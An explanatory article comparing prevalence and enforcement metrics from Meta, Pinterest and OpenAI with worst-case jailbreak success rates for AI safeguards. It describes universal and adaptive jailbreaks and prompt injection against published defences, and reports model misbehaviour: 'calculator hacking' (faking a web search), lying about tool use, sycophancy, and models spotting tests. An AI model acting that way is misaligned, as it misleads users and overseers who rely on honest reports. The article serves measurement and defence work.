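# Prevalence and enforcement metrics versus worst-case attack success rates for AI safeguards

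## What do prevalence and attack success rates count?

An AI safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or punishes harmful use of an AI model. Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need safeguards because a model that can teach chemistry or write software can also help somebody make a poison or break into a network. Two kinds of metrics describe how well safeguards work. Prevalence is the share of all use that contains rule-breaking content. Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, for which an attack obtains prohibited output. Prevalence comes from social media moderation and attack success rate from security research, and the same safeguard can do well on one and poorly on the other.

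*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by when they act in a model's life. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and they can train the model to refuse harmful requests (refusal training). They can surround the finished model with filters that use classifiers, which are automated systems that label a request, an answer or a whole conversation as harmful or acceptable. After release, they can monitor how people use the product. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two further measures for when a classifier flags possible misuse: extra instructions that steer the model's answer, and warnings or bans for the account. Developers usually run several safeguards at once because each one can fail, and a later one may stop what an earlier one let through.

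### A thousand conversations

Prevalence on a social media platform is the percentage of content views that are of content that breaks the platform's rules. Facebook gave this standard account in 2019, comparing it to measuring the percentage of nitrogen dioxide in the air. Staff estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of views, so a post seen by a million people counts a million times as much as a post seen by one. For AI models, prevalence is instead a share of messages, conversations or users, since a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader.

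Prevalence describes all use of a model, while enforcement metrics describe how the company responded to violations: how much it removed, whom it banned, how often appeals reversed its decisions, and how accurate its classifiers were. To illustrate classifier accuracy, suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations with a model break the rules and that a classifier checks all 1,000.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
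|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged items that violate the rules, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall, the share of violating items that the classifier flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable items that the classifier flags, is 12 out of 990, or about 1.2%. If the company blocks everything the classifier flags, two violating conversations still get through, and the prevalence of harm that reaches a user falls to 0.2%.

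Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is nearly useless here. This classifier labels 986 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, or 98.6%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99%.

Precision and the false-positive rate are also easy to confuse, but they have different denominators, and precision depends heavily on how common violations are. A 2023 post by Simon Cross, listed on the *Professional health and development* page of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), whose members moderate online platforms, equates better precision with a lower false-positive rate. This works as a rule of thumb for improving one classifier on one platform. But suppose violations become ten times rarer, so that 10 occur in 10,000 conversations. The same classifier still catches 8 of them, and its false-positive rate is still 1.2%, but it also flags about 121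 acceptable conversations, so its precision drops from 40% to about 6%. A good classifier therefore produces the most false alarms per real catch on the rarest harms, such as help with a biological weapon.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a miss would do. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* advises that several false positives for every false negative (a violation that goes unflagged) may be worth accepting when someone faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm. The table above has six false positives for every false negative.

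### What an attacker can get

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies distinguishes getting a model to say something toxic once from finding a recipe that a person can use repeatedly to extract accurate harmful information through a long process. His team looks for the second kind, called a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies thinks the public evidence is hard for outsiders to interpret, since posts on Twitter make models look trivially easy to break while some company papers make it look very hard. Part of the confusion comes from counting both kinds of success as jailbreaks.

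Researchers choose how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five kinds of dangerous request (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks) and called a jailbreak universal if its attack success rate passed 75% in at least one of the five. A threshold of 50% or 95% would have given a different number of universal jailbreaks.

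An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the reader knows which attack was used and what budget the attacker had, such as the number of attempts allowed. Attackers do better with ten tries than with one, and better when they have watched the defence at work than when they copy an old prompt from a forum. Researchers call an attacker adaptive if they study the defence and change their method in response.

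Prevalence is an average over everything users do, and most of them are asking about recipes, homework or code. Attack success rate covers only people trying to cause harm, who choose inputs that the defence handles badly. A system can therefore have an attack success rate of 90% even if only 0.2% of its conversations go wrong.

The two harmful conversations that the classifier missed in the table may have come from two unconnected people who happened to phrase a request oddly, or from one person who had worked out what the classifier misses and could repeat the trick at will. Averages such as prevalence, precision and recall are the same in both cases. In the first case, the classifier has ordinary gaps. In the second, someone has a method whose success rate may be near 100%, and the number of harmful conversations next month depends on how often that person uses it and whether they tell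 anyone.

### Moderators and security researchers

Each measure suits the work of the people who developed it. A platform with billions of posts cannot check each one before anybody reads it, and most single violations do limited damage. Facebook reasoned that online content causes harm by being seen. On that view, harm adds up across an audience, and a company can reduce it over time. Moderation teams manage it much as a factory manages defects, tracking volume, speed, errors and appeals.

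TSPA warns that the number of times people saw something is a poor guide to harm in areas such as human trafficking, where the people responsible try to avoid being noticed. Much the same is true of someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon, because only that person sees the conversation and they have strong reasons to keep it private.

Work in computer security starts by considering what an attacker could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 set out the principle that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. In security and cryptography, a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers, with plenty of computing power, cannot reliably get past it. Formal proofs cover every possible attacker within stated limits on computation.

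Machine learning adopted the same standard after about 2013, when researchers found that small changes to an image, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. The study of such deliberately misleading inputs is called adversarial machine learning. In this field, variants of simple, well-known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that the field forgot this lesson when it turned to language models. Many papers now test a defence against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse practice than what image researchers did a decade earlier.

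AI companies hired from both traditions. Anthropic's Safeguards team lists its specialisms as policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team monitors traffic to learn the prevalence of particular harms, and it also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the defences. Its head of enforcement and operations is Colleen Mearn, according to *Colleen Reding Mearn*, a profile from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy. She previously led policy and enforcement for dangerous content and medical misinformation at YouTube, then trust and safety operations at Clubhouse, an audio app. Anthropic also set up a Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to jailbreaks and on automated red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of *The Attacker Moves Second* and one of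 the researchers best known for breaking machine learning defences, joined the company from Google DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says he moved mainly for the chance to influence the design of large models before release.

OpenAI looks for expertise in both prevalence measurement and security in one person. Its job advertisement *Data Scientist, Safety* describes building "prevalence estimators" and weighing false positives against false negatives, and lists trust and safety, fraud, security analytics and alignment research as useful backgrounds. Meta, which owns Facebook, has added security expertise by hiring Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of an AI security company, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

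### Between the average and the worst case

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express the contrast mathematically. The loss on an input measures how badly the model does on it. Expected risk is the average loss over inputs drawn from ordinary use, and worst-case risk is the highest loss on any input that could occur. If the loss is 1 when a conversation produces harm and 0 otherwise, expected risk is prevalence, and worst-case risk is 1 if even one harmful conversation is possible.

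For a safeguard on a large model, that last figure is nearly always 1, so a company can't use it to judge whether this year's defence beats last year's. Uesato and colleagues instead use adversarial risk, *L*, which is the loss on the most damaging small alteration of an ordinary input, averaged over many ordinary inputs. An attack success rate is similar, because the attacker searches for the best way of asking and the tester averages the results over a list of harmful goals.

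Average and worst case are two ends of a range, and mathematicians have built measures between them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts a model as failing on an input only when more than a chosen share of random alterations cause an error. The smaller that share, the closer the test comes to the worst case. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2001), Spielman and Teng studied the running time of the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method. They let an adversary choose the worst possible input, altered it slightly at random, and averaged the running time over those alterations. Neither paper concerns chatbots, but real misuse also falls between the average and the worst case, because the people behind it have some skill, some patience and limited money.

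An average is easier to measure than a maximum. A large enough random sample gives a fair estimate of an average, with error in either direction, but no sample can establish a maximum. Finding the worst input for certain would require searching every possible input, which is infeasible, so testers run a particular attack and record its result, which Uesato and colleagues write as *L̂*. An attack can at most find the most damaging input, and it often finds a milder one, so *L̂* is always less than or equal to the true worst case, *L*. **Measured attack success is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could do.** Uesato and colleagues call the gap between *L̂* and *L* the model's "obscurity" to that attack, meaning that the model has weaknesses the attack does not find.

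Stronger attacks can greatly increase the measured success rate. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested image defences with stronger attacks, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% under the earlier attack to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads on a user's behalf). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the majority. The difference was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Averaged over the same set of defences on one small model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. A company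 that published the lower figure would have understated the risk because its test was weak.

The bound holds only if every success the tester counts is genuine. An automated grader that mistakes a vague or useless answer for real help will inflate the figure, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. The tester also needs to state the budget. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) handles this well. It reports figures from attackers who know the defence they face, and it identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack exceeded its budget.

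A result of zero needs the most careful reading. Timm and colleagues tested four current models, each against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and then 500 that experts assembled from the same techniques. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random jailbreaks and 385 of the 500 expert ones were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The models were the same in both runs. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that those two models are harder to break with widely available methods. But the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and Timm and colleagues say that their zero does not guarantee security.

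## How do online platforms measure prevalence and enforcement?

Platforms measure prevalence from a random sample of views. Meta has published prevalence figures for Facebook since May 2018 and has described its method in some detail.

### From a sample to a percentage

According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, Meta samples views either at random or by stratified sampling, which divides views into groups and samples each separately. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. At least two people label each item, and a third breaks ties. Hate speech depends heavily on language and local context, so Meta sends those samples to reviewers across languages and regions, as Kantor explains in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*.

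If reviewers label *n* views and find *k* violations, the estimated prevalence is *p̂* = *k*/*n*. Its standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate typically differs from the true value because of random sampling, is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true value in about 95% of samples.

Suppose reviewers label a simple random sample of 100,000 views and find 100 violations. The estimated prevalence is 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.08% to 0.12%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many labels. Narrowing it to 0.10% to 0.11% would take about 1.6 million labelled views.

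A company that samples some languages more heavily than others has to correct for this when estimating overall prevalence. Suppose 90% of views are in English and 10% in Burmese, and reviewers label 50,000 views in each. They find 40 violations in English (0.08%) and 140 in Burmese (0.28%). Pooling the samples would give 0.18%, which is far too high because Burmese makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the views. Weighting each rate by the language's share of views gives 0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 0.28% = 0.10%. The standard error is the square root of the sum, across languages, of the squared weight times *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, or about 0.012 percentage points here.

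For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper bound, for example "at most 0.05%". A simple random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would support that bound at 95% confidence. But a sample of that size could easily contain no violations whether the true rate was 0.005% or a hundred times smaller, so the bound gives little information about how rare these violations are.

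### Why count views instead of posts?

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes a piece of hate speech that people see a million times in 10 minutes, which the company considers far worse than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes. A count of posts would treat the two alike, and a measure of how long posts stay up would rank the second as worse. Counting views also covers every way a violation reaches people. Facebook lists four: the company finds the post only after people have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly clears it, or nobody ever detects or reports it.

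A view-based figure measures how much violating material people consume, but not how much they produce. In 2019 an outside advisory group asked Facebook to also publish the share of posts that break the rules. Plumb (2019), in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*, explained why the company did not make this a priority. A few posts get most of the views, so any estimate of the number of posts from a sample of views would be very uncertain. Posts that nobody views never enter the sample, and posts that the company removes early may not either. Facebook would therefore have needed a separate labelling operation to measure the share of posts.

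### Meta's figures from 2020 to 2026

Facebook first published an estimate of hate speech prevalence for the third quarter of 2020, when it said hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views, or 10 to 11 in every 10,000. A year later, Rosen put the figure at about 0.05% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Meta reported 0.02% to 0.03% for the last quarter of 2021.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, describes prevalence as steady in most areas, with two exceptions. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits this drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points, to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram,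 which Meta attributes to world events.

Changes in labelling can move a prevalence figure by more than the width of its narrow published range. In late 2025, measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. A reader who assumed the range covered all the uncertainty would have concluded that nudity itself had increased by about half.

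The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the company had calculated them fairly, in all material respects, and had suitable controls over the process. EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly or enforced its rules well. It also warned that a different but acceptable measurement technique could produce a materially different number. The audit is good evidence that Meta calculated its figures properly, but only for that quarter. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records later bugs, including one that made the company slightly overestimate the prevalence of fake accounts in early 2024.

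### Using AI to label the sample

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In its summary of the next report, which covers the first half of 2026, Meta does not specify which figures, if any, rely on AI labels. This matters most for nudity, where language models also did some of the enforcement. If the same model removes content and labels the sample used to measure prevalence, any violation it fails to recognise will stay on the platform and not be counted in the measured prevalence.

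Pinterest has published a much fuller account of an AI-assisted design. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that the company has run daily for over a year. It uses separate AI models to choose what to sample and to label it.

Existing safety models give each item a risk score, *s*. The system then picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by that score, so popular and suspicious items come up more often. On its own this would make the platform look much worse than it is. The estimator corrects for it by dividing each sampled item's views by the item's probability of selection, *p*:

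*θ̂* = Σ(*C*·*Y*/*p*) / Σ(*C*/*p*)

Here *C* is the item's number of views, and *Y* is 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. Since *p* is proportional to *C* × *s*, dividing by *p* gives each item a weight of roughly 1/*s*. An item with ten times the risk score of another is ten times as likely per view to be sampled, but counts for a tenth as much. A small constant added to every score gives every item some chance of selection. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

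At Pinterest, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. But weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights in the estimate.

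A large language model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, but when true prevalence is low, even a small false-positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If the model has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and the true prevalence is *θ*, the measured prevalence is *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the true value. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false positives.

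The corrected prevalence is (measured prevalence − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), but calculating it requires a good estimate of *f*. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 100,000 human labels, for the same reason that estimating prevalence did in the example above. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when *f* exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence. People also check a random part of the sample, and the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules. Outsiders can check the mathematics but not the results, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

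### What enforcement metrics leave out

Alongside prevalence, Meta publishes four counts of its own activity. Content actioned is the number of items it removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. The proactive rate is the share of those items that it found before any user reported them. Appealed content is what users asked it to look at again, and restored content is what it put back. For Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, Meta reported:

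| | Prevalence | Content actioned | Proactive rate | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Spam | not published | 1.2 billion | 99.6% | 21,600 | 54.1 million |

Content actioned can rise because the company got better at finding violations or because people posted more of them. It also leaves out anything the company blocked before it appeared, such as an attempt to create a fake account. The total also depends partly on how the company counts items. When Meta removed a post with four photos, it counted five items on Facebook (the post and each photo) but only one on Instagram.

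The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the platform found before users reported them, has the largest gap because it leaves out violating posts that stay up. If a platform had 1,000 hateful posts and removed 30, 29 of which it found before users reported them, its proactive rate would be 97%, regardless of the 970 posts still up. The rate also depends on how the platform counts user reports. In 2023, Meta stopped counting comments as user-reported when someone had reported only the post above them, and its proactive rate rose for several types of violation.

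The number of appeals is a poor guide to how often Meta is wrong. Some people never appeal, some appeal when they know they broke the rules, and Meta offers no appeal for the most serious violations, such as child exploitation imagery. Dividing restored content by appeals doesn't give a reversal rate either, because Meta also restores items on its own initiative. The spam row shows about 2,500 restored items for every appeal. Restore counts also leave out mistakes that nobody reviewed again. AI companies' counts of bans and appeals have similar gaps.

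Precision is a better measure of wrongful enforcement because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a random sample of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). The 2019 advisory group had asked for accuracy figures, and Facebook replied that accuracy is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about so much content. Meta first published global precision in its report for the third quarter of 2025.

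In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven actions on Facebook was a mistake. In March 2026, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. These figures can both be true because the first error rate is a share of the content Meta acted on, while the second is a share of everything people posted, which came to hundreds of billions of items. Precision doesn't count missed violations, and a company can improve it by acting only on the most blatant cases.

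### How much hate speech did Facebook remove?

This gap became a public dispute in 2021, when former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. Facebook was then reporting a proactive rate for hate speech of over 97%. One document, which CBS News quoted in *Whistleblower*, estimated that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of hate and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. Others that CBS News quoted from Haugen's complaint put action at about 2% of hate speech on the platform and deletions at less than 5%. These percentages don't all have the same denominator. An assessment from March 2021, which Citi Newsroom relayed from the *Wall Street Journal*, covered only automated removals and measured the removed posts' share of hate speech views.

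Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that removals were the wrong focus. The company removes a post automatically only when it is very confident that the post is hate speech, because a lower threshold would also catch posts that describe or condemn it. When it is less sure, it can show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence does, because it measures the hate speech people still see after all these steps.

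Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure of what users were exposed to. But his post did not give another figure for the share of hate speech that Facebook removed, and low prevalence is not a substitute for one. Suppose removals prevented 5% of all views of hate speech, and the remaining views made up 0.05% of everything people saw. Without any removals, prevalence would have been about 0.053%. In that case, prevalence would be low mainly because most posts aren't hateful and because Facebook limited the spread of some that were. In 2019, the advisory group had asked for content actioned as a proportion of all violating content. Facebook could not supply that figure without counting violating posts, which it had chosen not to prioritise.

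### Crime statistics and victim surveys

Facebook had set up that group, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, to judge whether its metrics were meaningful. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, who study criminal justice, chaired it, and its members were paid, according to Princeton SPIA (2019). The group did not audit the underlying data. It found the metrics reasonable and compared them to crime statistics, as Plumb recounts in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. Governments count the crimes that police learn of, but they also estimate the number of victims, crimes unknown to police, and offenders. The group advised Facebook to add similar measures. It also suggested weighting violations by seriousness, since prevalence counts a view of a mild insult the same as a view of a credible threat.

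A team at Instagram surveyed users about their bad experiences, much as criminologists find unreported crime by asking people what has happened to them. Arturo Bejar, who led user safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021, worked with the team. The survey, called Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, covered the previous seven days. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) reports that 51% of respondents had a negative experience on Instagram in that week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, or one removal for every 5,000 people with a bad experience. Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said they had been the target of bullying.

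The survey figures are higher than prevalence partly because the survey counted people over a week, while prevalence counts single views. Among users under 16, 26% recalled a bad experience in the past week from witnessing hostility over race, religion or identity, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. Meta put hate speech on Instagram at 0.02% to 0.03% of views in late 2021. If teenagers each saw 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, and 0.025% of views contained hate speech, spread evenly across users, about 30% of them would see at least one hateful post in a week. In reality, violations cluster, so fewer people would each see more of them.

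Bejar mainly objects that prevalence counts only what Meta's policies prohibit. During his first period at the company, well over 90% of the issues that people reported did not break the rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outside observer. A message can be frightening because of who sent it or how many came before it, and a reviewer who sees only one sampled item cannot know that.

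Facebook had answered a similar argument in 2019, when the advisory group proposed checking reviewers' decisions against users' reading of the rules. Plumb replied that many users don't know the rules and that some report in coordinated campaigns. Kantor adds that people report posts about rival sports teams and TV spoilers. These are good reasons not to treat every complaint as a violation, but they apply less well to a survey that asks a random sample of teenagers whether they received unwanted sexual advances.

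Surveys also have errors. Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of 13-to-15-year-olds had received such advances in the past week, then revised the figure to 13%. Even the lower figure is about one teenager in eight, and Bejar wants regulators to make companies publish such survey results every quarter. Dobi and colleagues propose a measure called user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. It would need no survey and would count people instead of views, but it would still miss distress caused by content that the rules allow.

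## How do AI companies estimate harm in ordinary use?

An AI company can estimate prevalence much as Meta does, by labelling a random sample of what its users see. But a new model has no user traffic to sample when the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI therefore tests each new model on a fixed set of difficult conversations, and in 2026 it described a way to forecast prevalence by replaying old conversations.

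### Production Benchmarks

By 2025, recent models scored close to perfect on OpenAI's standard test of requests for prohibited content, so the results no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a harder test called Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, in several languages and with many turns. A language model grades the answers. The score, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policies prohibit, so a score of 0.90 means that 10% of the answers broke the rules.

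In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scores 0.273 for mental health, a failure rate of 73%, and the October version scores 0.926. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Choosing cases this way may also exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI picked the conversations partly based on where older models had failed.

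OpenAI later published production rates for some of the same categories, which show how far apart the two figures are. These are for GPT-5.4, from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

| | Failures on the benchmark | Violations per 100,000 answers in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
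| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The benchmark's failure rate for harassment is about 330 times the rate in real use. Sexual content was the most common of the five violations in real use but ranked third on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 also produced extremist content and helped with non-violent crime in real use, although it never failed the benchmark in either category.

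Production Benchmarks don't give an attack success rate either. The conversations are fixed, so nobody adapts them to the model under test, and there is no attacker's budget to report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renames the score "safe completion rate". It repeats the warning about average traffic and adds that the tests run without the safeguards that surround the deployed model.

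A fixed test can still show whether a new model is better than an old one. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), OpenAI compared a fixed test with a random sample of live answers. GPT-5's main model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o on the test, and in early live use the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The test predicted the size of the drop quite well but did not measure how common sycophancy had been before the drop.

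### How many people is 0.15%?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) used live traffic to estimate how many users showed signs of serious distress. The table gives its percentages, and the last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, according to Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*.

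| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI called conversations like these "extremely rare", while a news report was headlined *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Both descriptions are accurate. The percentage is more useful for comparing months or models, and the number of people is more useful for deciding how much effort the problem deserves. Adding the rows together would overstate the total because some people show more than one kind of sign.

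The share of users flagged is three to seven times the share of messages flagged, because a single flagged message is enough to count a person and most people who show signs of distress also ask ChatGPT about other things. Dividing the share of messages by the share of users gives the number of flagged messages per flagged user, as a fraction of the messages an average user sends. For psychosis or mania, this is 0.01/0.07, or one seventh. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, a flagged user sends about five that show signs of psychosis or mania.

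The share of users and the share of messages can also change separately. If the same people sent twice as many worrying messages, the share of messages would roughly double but the share of users would stay the same. The suicide figures are harder to compare because OpenAI's share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while its share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

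These percentages count people who may need a careful answer, whether or not they got one, so they don't measure harmful output. OpenAI published only relative changes in the quality of the answers. It estimated that its October update reduced unsatisfactory responses in live traffic by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health emergencies and about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad answers.

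As with Pinterest's labels, a small false-positive rate can greatly inflate estimates this low. If OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 0.035% of users for psychosis or mania, half of the estimated 560,000 people would have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, and says its estimates may change significantly. It did not publish the classifier's precision or recall, so outsiders cannot correct the figures.

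### Forecasting prevalence before release

Deployment Simulation applies prevalence measurement to a model before its release. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes its own answer to that message. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model grades each answer against a written definition of every known kind. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

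OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The company tracked 20 behaviours, 11 of which were types of prohibited or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty by the model, such as lying about its use of tools, and have little to do with misuse.

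Hateful content is a typical example. GPT-5.2 had produced it in about 18 of every 100,000 answers. The simulation forecast a rise to 25 for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 39, about 1.6 times the forecast. Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues investigated such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any difference from real use must come from the simulation. They found that a perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the largest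 error to a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was software that generated answers differently from the live product, which OpenAI has since fixed.

#### Is it better than simpler methods?

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and Production Benchmarks predicted whether each type of prohibited content would become more or less common. They looked at the 13 cases, across three releases, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the benchmarks in 7 (54%).

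Three of the benchmarks' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the benchmark could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the benchmarks 7 out of 10. Counting all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the benchmarks in 16. The simulation seems better at predicting the direction of change, but the gap between 92% and 54% is based on few cases and is partly due to one benchmark that had become too easy.

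The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than this on average. Its estimate was closer to the real rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a decision about release. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group. The simulation's main advantage is that it can predict a new problem, which the assumption of no change cannot do. How far a company can trust such a prediction depends on how often the simulation makes errors like the one for calculator hacking.

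OpenAI pre-registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, recording them and the scoring rules in advance. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed a final, revised set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found two errors in the figures it was comparing its method against. Both had made the simulation look better, and the results above include the corrections.

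#### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional test cases. This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations.

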